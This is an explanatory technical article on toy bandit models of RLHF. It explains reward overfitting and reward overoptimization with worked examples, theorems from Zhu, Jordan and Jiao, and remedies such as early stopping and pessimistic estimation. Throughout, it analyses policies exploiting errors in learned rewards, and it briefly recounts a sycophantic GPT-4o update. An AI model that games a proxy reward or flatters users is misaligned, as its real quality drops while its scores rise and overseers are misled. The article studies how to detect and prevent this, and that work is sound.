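# Simplified models of RLHF for studying reward overfitting and overoptimization

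## Learning from human comparisons, and the two failures the small models reproduce

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a numerical score to those comparisons, then train the model to give answers that score highly. The score is only an estimate of what people want, and it regularly fails in two ways. It can get worse at predicting new comparisons as developers keep fitting it, which is called reward overfitting. The answers can also get worse while their score keeps rising, which is called reward overoptimization. Full training runs are expensive and hard to analyse, so researchers have built very small models of the process, some with only two or three possible answers, to find out what causes each failure.

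### From demonstrations to a trained policy

RLHF starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Supervised fine-tuning produces a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Developers keep a copy as the reference policy, π0, and later discourage the trained policy from straying far from it.

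Demonstrations are costly, and for qualities like tone or caution there may be no single correct answer to write down. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's statistics, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In their example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer gives only the name Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. The user preferred the other answer, which names Cyril Ramaphosa as president as of the model's last update and adds a reminder to check recent sources.

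In PRISM, two different models wrote those answers, whereas in a typical RLHF run the developers sample most of the answers from their own policy. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller four to nine answers to rank per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

A comparison records which answer won but not a score for either. To infer scores, RLHF assumes that each answer has a true reward r*, the quality the designer wants, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, under which answer i beats answer j with probability σ(r*(i) − r*(j)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Two answers of equal reward each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% win rate, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. If, for illustration, the Ramaphosa answer has a true reward of 1 and the Zuma answer 0, 27 comparisons in 100 will still favour Zuma. Win rates depend only on the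 gaps between rewards, so adding ten to every reward leaves them unchanged, and developers fix the zero point by convention.

The learned reward r̂ is an estimate of r*, and in practice it is a second language model whose final layer outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimising cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability r̂ gave to the answer that won. If r̂ puts Ramaphosa ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31 when Ramaphosa wins and 1.31 when Zuma wins. A reward that gives both answers equal probability always has a loss of 0.69. Over many comparisons with a true gap of 1, the correct r̂ has an average loss of 0.58, the lowest of any gap. An r̂ with a gap of 5 averages 1.35, about twice the loss from equal probabilities, because its loss is so large whenever the lower-scored answer wins. The reward that minimises this loss on the observed comparisons is the maximum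 likelihood estimate (MLE).

The last step is the reinforcement learning. The policy generates answers, r̂ scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, PPO) raises the probability of those that score well. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, measured by the KL divergence:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π0(a)), summed over answers a.

The policy is then trained to maximise the average learned reward minus KL/λ, where λ is the optimisation strength, so a large λ means a weak penalty. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

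The exact solution to this objective makes π(a) proportional to π0(a)·exp(λ·r̂(a)). Suppose the reference policy gives our two answers 50% each and r̂ scores Ramaphosa 1 higher than Zuma. At λ = 1, the optimal policy picks Ramaphosa 73% of the time, with a KL of 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At λ = 3, the probability rises to 95% and the KL to 0.50 nats. Ouyang and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.02, which corresponds to λ = 50. At that setting, the optimal policy almost never picks Zuma.

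### The two failures as researchers first met them

The InstructGPT paper contains the standard report of reward overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model for one epoch (one pass through the comparisons) because the validation loss became obviously worse with more. When they shuffled all the pairs from the ranked lists into one dataset, the model overfitted before finishing even one pass. An answer from a list of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on it up to eight times. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this overfitting.

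The usual reference for overoptimization is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, which let them measure the true reward throughout. As KL grew, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern two years earlier with human judges. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts under a range of KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Their caption for this result confusingly uses the word "overfits".

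*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines overoptimization as a regime in which raising the proxy reward (another name for r̂) strictly lowers the true reward, so a plateau does not count. In the paper's theoretical model, the gain over the reference policy can grow no faster than the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of KL. This bound explains why improvement stops, but explaining why the true reward then falls also requires looking at the errors in r̂.

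Something similar happened in a deployed product. Lambert's course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* recounts how OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model would endorse almost anything a user said. The training had included a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update did well on offline benchmarks and trial users preferred it, although expert testers had said it felt off.

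### Why a good test score does not rule out overoptimization

Developers can detect overfitting by testing the learned reward on held-out comparisons, which are pairs they set aside before training it. Detecting overoptimization requires scoring the optimised policy's own answers with the true reward. Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, mostly the reference policy, while optimisation shifts the policy towards answers that this source seldom produces.

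The clearest evidence that overoptimization can occur without overfitting comes from ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. ROUGE isn't fitted to human comparisons, so it can't overfit them. Yet when Stiennon and colleagues optimized summaries for ROUGE, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than it did with their learned rewards.

Lambert's conclusion from cases like this seems too strong. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, he writes that in overfitting the model fails to generalise, while in overoptimization the metric itself "was never quite right". The same chapter describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped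 carrying over to the other. Both reward models were estimates of the same preferences, so the gap can come from a failure to generalise but not from a badly chosen metric.

Gao and colleagues found mixed evidence for a link between overfitting and overoptimisation. Weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation suggests a link. But training a reward model for four epochs instead of one did not change the gold reward after optimisation, while training for one epoch on four times as much data gave a substantially higher gold reward. Any overfitting from the extra epochs therefore did not measurably harm the policy. The two failures are separate symptoms, and whether they share a cause has to be tested by experiment.

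### One prompt, K answers, and a table of rewards

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) simplify RLHF enough that that question has an exact answer. They credit John Schulman, a co-author of the Gao study, with the idea of reproducing both failures in a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner makes one choice among finitely many options (arms) and receives a reward.

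The simplified model keeps a single prompt, whose K possible answers become the arms of a bandit. The reward model becomes a table with one number per arm, so learning about one arm reveals nothing about another unless the data compare them. The policy becomes K probabilities that add up to 1. Each data point consists of a pair of arms drawn from a fixed distribution over pairs and a winner drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. This changes the reinforcement learning stage less than it might seem, since Ouyang and colleagues already called that stage a bandit environment, in which each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward.

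What the reduction buys is exact calculation. The experimenter knows r* and the distribution over pairs, so the expected held-out loss is a finite sum and needs no test set. The solution given earlier supplies the policy at every λ, and with it the KL and the true reward Σ π(a)·r*(a). (The formula for the true reward printed in the paper carries an extra factor of λ that should not be there.)

Adding a third answer to the running example shows how much this makes visible. The new answer is a long, confident biography of the wrong person, with a true reward of 0. The reference policy produces it once in a thousand tries, and the other two answers share the remaining probability equally. The learned reward is exactly right for those two answers, but its table gives the biography 4 instead of 0.

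| Optimisation strength λ | KL (nats) | Learned reward of the policy | True reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 2.18 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 6.29 | 3.81 | 0.06 |

The true reward rises and then collapses, while the learned reward keeps climbing. A held-out test would be unlikely to reveal this fault, because only about four in 1,000 pairs of different answers drawn from the reference policy include the biography. The learned reward's expected loss is 0.588, against 0.582 for a perfect reward. That difference of 0.006 is smaller than the variation of about 0.014 expected from chance alone in a test of 1,000 pairs.

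Overfitting can also occur without overoptimization. In the earlier example of two answers with a true gap of 1, a learned gap of 5 gives a held-out loss of 1.35, which is worse than guessing. But the policy still moves towards the better answer at every λ, and the true reward never falls.

Lambert, following a talk by Schulman, lists three sources of error in RLHF: the reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences, it may fit its training data too closely, and policy training may go wrong. The simplified model also rules out the first and third, because a table with a free entry for every arm can represent any r* and an exact formula replaces policy training. If the MLE still leads to a bad policy, the cause is the finite sample of comparisons.

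The biography example does not yet count as a reproduction because it assumes the reward error. A successful small model must produce the error through ordinary reward training, and the failure must disappear when the experimenter removes the cause. One removable cause is a shortage of data. Zhu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed distribution over pairs, the MLE converges to r* as comparisons accumulate, and both failures vanish with the error. Such a result shows only that a cause is sufficient in a bandit, which omits much of real training, including the neural network that generalizes from one answer to another. The case of interest is a finite dataset in which some arm rarely appears, and three arms are enough to construct it.

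## Three options and one unlucky comparison

Zhu and colleagues build their example from three arms with true rewards r* = (1, 0, 0). The answers about the South African president fit this setup. Arm 1 is the answer that names Ramaphosa, arm 2 is the one that names Zuma, and arm 3 is the long biography of the wrong person. Labellers compare arms 1 and 2 a thousand times, arms 1 and 3 once, and arms 2 and 3 never.

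With a true gap of 1, arm 1 beats each of the others with probability 0.73. Over a thousand comparisons with arm 2, chance mostly averages out, and arm 1 wins about 731 times, give or take 14. Arm 3 is compared only once, against arm 1, and wins with probability 0.27.

### How one comparison produces an infinite reward

Suppose that arm 3 wins. Write d for the learned gap r̂(1) − r̂(2), and g for the learned gap r̂(3) − r̂(1), so that a positive g ranks the biography above the correct answer. If arm 1 has won 731 of its comparisons with arm 2, the summed cross-entropy loss is

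731·ln(1 + e^(−d)) + 269·ln(1 + e^d) + ln(1 + e^(−g)).

The table has a free entry for every arm, so d and g can vary independently. As d grows, one of the two terms in d falls and the other rises, and their sum is smallest at d = ln(731/269) = 1.00, which is the true gap. The single term in g keeps falling as g grows, from 0.69 at g = 0 to 0.13 at g = 2, 0.007 at g = 5 and 0.00005 at g = 10. The maximum likelihood estimate therefore puts arm 3 infinitely far above arm 1. If arm 1 had won the single comparison, the estimate would have put arm 3 infinitely far below. Both estimates are wrong because the true g is −1, but the order of the two arms is wrong only when arm 3 wins.

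The single comparison is very weak support for a conclusion as extreme as an infinite reward. Arm 3 wins it with probability 0.27 under the true rewards and with probability 1 if arm 3's reward is infinite, so the infinite reward makes the observed data only 3.7 times as probable as the true rewards do. The MLE is the value with the highest likelihood, however small its advantage over other values. After training, the table holds one number for each arm and doesn't record that the estimate for arm 2 is based on a thousand comparisons and the estimate for arm 3 on only one.

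### When the estimate is finite

In 1957 Lester Ford Jr found a necessary and sufficient condition for the Bradley–Terry model to have a finite and unique MLE, given some convention for the zero point. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the condition, which is that whenever the arms are divided into two groups, some arm in each group must have beaten some arm in the other at least once. Equivalently, if an arrow is drawn from winner to loser for every comparison, there must be a path along the arrows from any arm to any other.

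To see why this condition is necessary, suppose one group has beaten the other but never lost to it. Raising the rewards of the whole winning group by the same amount leaves the probabilities of comparisons within each group unchanged, because they depend only on reward gaps. It also makes every observed result between the groups more probable, so raising the rewards further always improves the fit. A single win by the other group would eventually stop this, because the loss on that comparison grows without limit as the groups move apart.

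The division that matters here separates arm 3 from arms 1 and 2. For the estimate to be finite, arm 3 must have won at least once and lost at least once. A single comparison can't provide both, so the estimate was going to be infinite whichever answer the labeller preferred. Two comparisons can be enough, even against different opponents. For example, arm 3 could lose to arm 1 and beat arm 2, provided arms 1 and 2 have each beaten the other.

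Developers can plan the number of comparisons but not their results, and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that Ford's condition is informative only after all the results are in. The paper also describes an earlier result by Simons and Yao for designs that compare every pair. It guarantees a finite MLE with high probability if there are enough comparisons and the true rewards are not too far apart. The rewards must be close because a finite MLE requires the worse arm to win sometimes. With a true gap of 5, the worse arm wins about one comparison in 150, so a developer could collect a hundred comparisons and still have an infinite estimate. That estimate would not harm the policy, because it would still rank the better arm first.

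Arm 3's situation is fairly common in ordinary RLHF data; the artificial part of the example is arm 2's thousand comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank the answers to each prompt. In a single ranking without ties, the top answer has no losses and the bottom answer has no wins, so Ford's condition fails. A reward table fitted separately to each such prompt would spread its entries infinitely far apart. Real reward models avoid this partly because it is hard to change a neural network's score for one answer without changing its scores for similar ones.

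### Where the 0.09 comes from

The example so far fixes how many times labellers compare each pair. Zhu and colleagues also prove a version that picks each pair at random. Each of the n comparisons is between arms 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and between arms 1 and 2 otherwise. The expected number of comparisons involving arm 3 is therefore one for any n.

Their Theorem 2.2 shows that the MLE can overfit. For any n above 500, there is a three-armed bandit (this one) where, with probability at least 0.09, the MLE's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of r* by an arbitrarily large amount. Corollary 2.3 shows that, with the same probability, the policy that maximises r̂ without a KL penalty earns a true reward at least 1 below the best possible, which in this bandit means it always chooses an arm worth nothing.

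The figure of 0.09 is a product of two probabilities. The chance that labellers compare arms 1 and 3 exactly once is

n · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) = (1 − 1/n)^(n−1),

which is 0.368 at n = 500 and stays close to that for larger n. Zhu and colleagues round it down to 0.36. Arm 3 then wins with probability 0.269, which they round down to 0.26. The product is 0.094.

This lower bound is loose because it omits the cases where arm 3 wins two comparisons out of two, or three out of three, which have the same effect on the MLE. Including them raises the probability that the MLE wrongly ranks arm 3 infinitely above arm 1 to about 0.11. The loss is also infinite when arm 1 wins every comparison with arm 3, because the MLE then assigns zero probability to a win for arm 3, which has a true probability of 27%. Overfitting in the theorem's sense therefore occurs in about half of all datasets, but the policy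 fails in about one in nine.

These results are consistent with Theorem 2.1 in the same paper, which shows that the MLE converges to r* when the distribution over pairs is fixed. In Theorem 2.2, the distribution depends on n, so that arm 3 appears in only a few comparisons however large n is. If a developer instead fixes the share of comparisons between arms 1 and 3 at one in a thousand and keeps collecting data, the problem fades.

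| Total comparisons | Arms 1 and 3 never meet | Arm 3 wins every meeting | Arm 1 wins every meeting | Each wins at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 11% | 40% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 6% | 40% | 49% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 7% | 93% |
| 30,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Only the last column has a finite MLE. By 10,000 comparisons the dangerous case, in which arm 3 wins every meeting, has all but disappeared, and most of the remaining infinite estimates have the right sign. (Theorem 2.1 also needs a link between every arm and the rest. If labellers never compare arm 3 with anything, no amount of data will settle its reward.)

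Zhu and colleagues argue that their construction imitates a setting in which the number of samples is comparable to the number of quantities to learn. RLHF for language models seems to fit that setting. Developers who want more preference data usually collect new prompts and answers rather than asking more people to compare the old ones, so the number of comparisons per answer stays small as the dataset grows.

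Theorem 2.2 is a weaker reproduction of overfitting than it looks, though, because the unlucky pair makes up only 1/n of the test data, just as it does of the training data. Suppose that n is 1,000 and training stops at g = 10, which is already a very confident mistake. The expected loss on that pair is 7.3, compared with 0.58 under the correct reward, but the loss averaged over all comparisons rises by just 0.007. To raise it by 0.1, g would have to reach about 138, and gradient descent would never get there in practice, because g grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The visible overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw after one epoch would need many sparsely compared answers.

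Corollary 2.3 does not have this weakness. A policy that picks the arm with the highest learned reward will pick arm 3 whenever g is above zero.

### How the true reward moves as optimisation gets stronger

Corollary 2.3 concerns only the end point, where the KL penalty has vanished. To see what happens on the way there, one needs the policy at every optimisation strength λ. The solution given earlier has a short proof. Let Z be the sum of π0(a)·exp(λ·r̂(a)) over all arms, and let π_λ(a) = π0(a)·exp(λ·r̂(a))/Z. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives, for any policy π,

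E_π[r̂] − KL(π‖π0)/λ = (ln Z)/λ − KL(π‖π_λ)/λ.

Training maximises the left side. On the right, ln Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The unique best choice is therefore π = π_λ. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof and also concludes from the same equation that any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly KL(π‖π_λ)/λ.

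Now let λ increase slightly. Since ln π_λ(a) = ln π0(a) + λ·r̂(a) − ln Z, and the derivative of ln Z is the policy's average learned reward E[r̂], each arm's probability changes at the rate

dπ_λ(a)/dλ = π_λ(a)·(r̂(a) − E[r̂]).

An arm gains probability if its learned reward is above the policy's current average, and loses probability if it is below. Multiplying by r*(a) and adding up over the arms gives the rate at which the true reward changes:

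dE[r*]/dλ = E[r*·r̂] − E[r*]·E[r̂] = Cov(r*, r̂).

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity for the covariance of a learned score with any other quantity. The covariance has to be taken under the current policy, over the answers it now produces. A little more optimisation raises the true reward if answers with high learned rewards also tend to have high true rewards, and lowers it if they tend to have low ones. At an interior peak of the true reward, the covariance is zero.

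Replacing r* with r̂ turns the covariance into a variance, which is never negative. So the learned reward of the exact policy cannot fall as λ increases, no matter what mistakes the table contains. Overoptimization begins when the covariance with the true reward turns negative while r̂ still varies among the answers the policy produces.

A developer could estimate Cov(r*, r̂) on answers from the reference policy, and if it were positive, the first small step of optimisation would increase the true reward. Later steps might not, because the probabilities that weight the covariance keep changing. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that, in the present notation, the true reward at λ minus the true reward at the start is exactly Cov(r*, exp(λ·r̂))/Z, with the covariance taken under the reference policy. Rare mistakes matter so much because the exponential grows quickly with the learned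 reward. At λ = 2, an arm with a learned reward of 0 has a weight of 1, while arms with learned rewards of 1 and 3 have weights of about 7 and 403.

### A curve that rises and then falls

The reference policy π0 = (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) produces the biography, arm 3, on average once in fifty tries. The learned reward is r̂ = (1, 0, 3), which is the result if arm 3 wins its only comparison and training stops at g = 2. The learned rewards for arms 1 and 2 equal their true rewards.

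Only arm 1 has any true reward, so the policy's true reward is π(1), the probability of the correct answer. The covariance simplifies to π(1)·(1 − E[r̂]), where 1 is the learned reward of the correct answer and E[r̂] is the policy's average learned reward. The true reward therefore rises until E[r̂] reaches 1, then falls.

| λ | π(1), the true reward | π(2) | π(3) | Learned reward | Cov(r*, r̂) | KL (nats) |
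|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.582 | 0.353 | 0.065 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.835 | 0.606 | 0.263 | 0.131 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.220 | 0.181 | 1.14 | −0.08 | 0.34 |
| 1.5 | 0.489 | 0.109 | 0.401 | 1.69 | −0.34 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.662 | 2.28 | −0.38 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.940 | 2.88 | −0.11 | 3.48 |

At first the correct answer and the biography both gain probability from the Zuma answer. The biography's probability grows proportionally faster, but it starts so small that this hardly matters. At λ = 0.835 the biography gains probability exactly as fast as the Zuma answer loses it, so the correct answer stops gaining. After that, the correct answer loses probability to the biography. By λ = 1.5 the policy's true reward is back where it started, while its learned reward has tripled and it has moved about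 one nat from the reference policy.

The early improvement depends on the bad arm starting out rare. Under a uniform reference policy, the average learned reward starts at 1.33, which is above the learned reward of arm 1, so the true reward falls from the start. It drops from 0.33 to 0.23 at λ = 0.5 and to 0.11 at λ = 1. When arms 1 and 2 start out equally likely, the true reward rises at first only if the reference policy gives arm 3 a probability below 1/(1 + 2g), which is 20% for g = 2.

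A probability of 2% makes the table easy to read but doesn't quite match the data. If labellers compared pairs of answers drawn from this policy, they would compare arms 1 and 3 about 41 times for every thousand comparisons of arms 1 and 2, and arm 3 would almost certainly lose some of them. One comparison per thousand corresponds to a reference probability of about 0.0005 for arm 3. With the same r̂, the true reward then climbs much higher, to 0.84 at λ = 2.07 with a KL of 0.52, before it collapses in the same way. A rarer mistake therefore allows more real progress before the collapse, which makes the collapse harder to anticipate.

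The peak also falls as the error grows. With a reference probability of 2%, it is 0.606 for g = 2, 0.521 for g = 5 and 0.497 for g = 10. At the exact MLE of Theorem 2.2, where g is infinite, there is no rise, only the collapse, because any positive λ puts all of the policy's probability on arm 3. The familiar curve therefore requires a learned reward that is wrong about arm 3 by a finite amount.

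### What happens on average

The curve above applies to the unlucky 27% of datasets. In the other 73%, arm 1 wins the single comparison. If training then stops at a learned gap of the same size but opposite sign (g = −2), r̂ is (1, 0, −1), and the true reward rises steadily towards 1.

Averaged over the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, the true reward never collapses. It is 0.49 at the start and 0.67 at λ = 0.835, and it stays between 0.71 and 0.73 from λ = 1.5 onwards. The average matters because Gao et al. and Stiennon et al. measured quality across many prompts. If every prompt were its own three-armed bandit with its own single comparison, a developer who averaged over prompts would see a plateau and miss the collapse on a quarter of them.

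The plateau becomes a fall only when there are more rare arms. Suppose each of m worthless arms meets arm 1 exactly once. Arm 1 keeps the top place only if it wins all m comparisons, which happens with probability 0.731^m. Under unlimited optimisation, the average true reward equals this probability. It is 0.73 for one rare arm, 0.39 for three, 0.21 for five and 0.04 for ten. Zhu and colleagues briefly note that with more arms the probability of an arbitrarily large loss comes close to 1. This deserves more emphasis, because a language model has an enormous number of rare answers to any prompt, and one that the reward model badly overrates is enough to misdirect the policy.

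In the preprint's introduction, Zhu and colleagues claim to "pinpoint the root cause" of both failures, which they identify as the inadequacy of cross-entropy loss for datasets with long tails of rarely compared answers. In the abstract of the version published at ICML in 2024, they write more cautiously of "potential reasons". The cautious wording is better, because in the preprint's conclusion they attribute the failures to variance in the preference data and say that bias may also contribute. The bandit example can't show the effect of bias, since its labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The loss function also isn't at fault by itself, since it estimates arm 2's reward almost perfectly.

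### Are the infinite rewards an artefact?

No real reward model outputs infinity. Developers stop training after an epoch or two and often penalise large parameters. If the failure depended on an infinite reward, it would matter little in practice.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) had already proved a relevant result in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Their Theorem 3.9 uses a bandit with four arms, here called A, B, C and D, whose rewards depend on shared parameters. The rewards are θ₁ + θ₂ for A, θ₁ for B, 0 for C and θ₂ for D. A third parameter affects no reward, but the three must sum to zero and their vector can have a length of at most 2, so every reward stays finite. The true values are θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 0.1. Labellers compare A with B in all but one of the n comparisons, which allows an accurate estimate of θ₂, and compare B with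 C once.

B is the worse arm, but it wins that comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, the MLE makes θ₁ about as large as the bound allows, which is about 1.36 if the estimate of θ₂ is accurate.

| Arm | True reward | Learned reward after the upset |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A policy based on this table picks A and earns −0.9, when it could have earned 0.1 from D. The proof bounds the average loss from below by multiplying 0.26 by 0.5 (a lower bound on the chance that the comparisons of A with B come out close enough to even) and by the lost reward of 1. This gives 0.13, and the theorem's bound is an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Bounding the parameters keeps the error finite but does not correct the ranking.

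A penalty on large rewards can do better, and the three-arm bandit is simple enough to show by how much. The penalty adds (γ/2)·(r̂(1)² + r̂(2)² + r̂(3)²) to the summed loss. Any positive γ makes the estimate finite and forces its three entries to sum to zero, which fixes its zero point. With 731 wins for arm 1 over arm 2 and one win for arm 3 over arm 1, the minimum lies at the following values.

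| γ | r̂(1) | r̂(2) | r̂(3) | g = r̂(3) − r̂(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.86 | −1.86 | 2.72 | 3.58 |
| 0.1 | −0.25 | −1.25 | 1.49 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.37 | −0.63 | 0.26 | −0.10 |

Arm 3 has the highest reward until γ reaches about 1.5, where it ties with arm 1. When both arms have reward x, arm 2 must have reward −2x, so the gap d between arms 1 and 2 is 3x. At the tie, arm 3's single win pushes its reward up with a force of σ(0) = 1/2, and the penalty pulls it down with a force of γx. These forces balance when x = 1/(2γ). The thousand comparisons hold d very close to 1, so x is about 1/3 and γ is about 1.5.

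The complaint is therefore half right. Finite rewards do not prevent the failure, since a weak penalty still leaves arm 3 in first place with an ordinary-looking score. But a strong enough penalty corrects the ranking, and at γ = 2 it still leaves a gap of 0.99 between arms 1 and 2. One can read the penalty as a prior belief that rewards follow a bell curve with variance 1/γ. The true rewards in this bandit have a variance of 2/9, so a developer who knew that would choose γ = 4.5 and avoid the problem.

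Nobody knows the spread of the true rewards in advance, and the threshold for γ depends on it. The threshold is roughly 3/(2d), where d is the gap between the true rewards of arms 1 and 2, so if arm 1 were only 0.2 better, γ would have to exceed 7.5. Even at γ = 2, arm 3 still scores 0.89 above arm 2, although the two are equally worthless. The penalty also treats an entry the same way whether it rests on one comparison or a thousand. Pessimism and Iterative Data Smoothing, the remedies that Zhu and colleagues propose, are instead meant to limit the estimated rewards of arms that rarely appear in the data.

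## Early stopping, pessimism and softened labels tested on the same problem

In the unlucky dataset, arm 3 won its only comparison. A remedy has to keep arm 1 ranked first without distorting the estimate for arm 2. Developers could stop training early, subtract a penalty from the rewards of rarely compared arms, or use the reward model to soften its own training labels.

### Stopping after one step, or after many

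Set every reward to zero and take one gradient step on the average cross-entropy loss, with learning rate α. While all rewards are equal, the slope of each comparison's loss is −1/2 in the winner's reward and +1/2 in the loser's, whichever arms they are. Every comparison therefore pushes its winner up and its loser down by the same amount, and after one step

r̂(a) = (α/2n)·(wins of a − losses of a).

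This is Theorem 3.1 of the paper in which Zhu and colleagues introduced Iterative Data Smoothing (IDS). They omit the factor 1/2n, which does not affect the order of the arms. Arm 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, so its score is 461. Arm 2 scores −462 and arm 3 scores 1. An arm's score cannot exceed the number of comparisons it took part in, so a single lucky win cannot rank arm 3 first.

The sizes of the rewards can still be wrong. With α = 2.17, arm 1 leads arm 2 by 1, which is correct, but it leads arm 3 by only 0.5. With α = 10, it leads arm 2 by 4.6. A single step depends on the slope of the loss at zero, not on where its minimum lies, so α sets the scale of the rewards. The order can be wrong too, because an arm's score depends on how many comparisons it appears in as well as the share it wins. An arm that wins 60 of 100 comparisons scores 20, while one that wins 9 of 10 scores 8.

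More training steps correct the scale, and this bandit leaves plenty of time for them. Suppose a developer updates the table after every comparison with a learning rate of 0.01. After one pass through the data, the gap between arms 1 and 2 is already about 0.98. Arm 3's value changes only when its single comparison comes up, and it overtakes arm 1 after roughly 60 passes. Reaching the gap of 2 used in the earlier example takes about 620 passes.

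It is hard to know when to stop. The held-out loss gives no usable warning because the pair is too rare to affect it much. After the first few passes, the loss rises by about a millionth per pass. A developer who trained for 100 passes would see a flat curve and end up with the wrong arm ranked first.

Real reward models overfit much sooner than this table does. Zhu and colleagues offer Theorem 3.1 as an explanation of why one epoch of training works well, but the theorem covers only the first gradient step, and an epoch on a real dataset contains hundreds or thousands. A neural network can also change its score for one answer a great deal in a single step, whereas a table entry moves by at most the learning rate. Reports differ on whether training for more than one epoch hurts in practice. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, describes a "catastrophic collapse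 in performance" when reward models train on the same data for a second epoch. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a paper on evaluating reward models, calls one epoch common practice but cites several recent works with strong results from two or more.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Early stopping protects arm 1 only because the table's entry for arm 3 changes slowly in training. Pessimism uses the comparison counts directly. Zhu and colleagues proposed pessimistic MLE in 2023, in the same paper as the four-arm example. Their algorithm builds a confidence set of reward functions around the MLE, which contains the true reward function with probability at least 1 − δ. It scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any function in the set assigns to it, and picks the policy with the highest score.

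Comparisons measure only gaps, so the algorithm scores every arm relative to a reference, and the authors suggest one that is common in the data. With arm 1 as the reference, the pessimistic score of arm a in the three-arm dataset is

r̂(a) − r̂(1) − c/√N(a),

where N(a) is the number of comparisons between a and arm 1, and c sets the width of the confidence set. (In larger designs, indirect comparisons through other arms also reduce the penalty.) The penalty is 0.03c for arm 2 and c for arm 3. Arm 1 has no penalty, and another arm replaces it only if its estimated lead exceeds its own uncertainty.

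The guarantee has a short proof. If the confidence set contains the true reward, no policy's pessimistic score is above its true value. The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic score, so its true value is at least the pessimistic score of the best policy. That score is below the best policy's true value by at most about twice the best policy's own penalty, so the chosen policy's loss is no larger than that. The bound doesn't depend on uncertainty about the other arms. In the four-arm example, where the MLE loses at least 0.1 on average however much data there is, the loss under pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The best arm, D, never appears in a comparison, but its reward is the parameter θ₂, which the many comparisons of A with B measure well. Coverage in this theorem therefore means that the data measure whatever the best arm's reward depends on, even if they don't include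 that arm. The 2023 paper also proves a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same level of coverage.

The guarantee needs bounded rewards. Arm 3 loses first place only if c exceeds its learned lead g. With the exact MLE, g is infinite, so no finite penalty is enough. If the table must sum to zero and have length at most 2, as in the four-arm example, the MLE puts arm 3 about 1.8 above arm 1, and c = 2 restores the order. In the theorem, c grows roughly exponentially with the bound, because when rewards may be very large, a comparison's outcome can be nearly certain while providing little information about the size of the gap.

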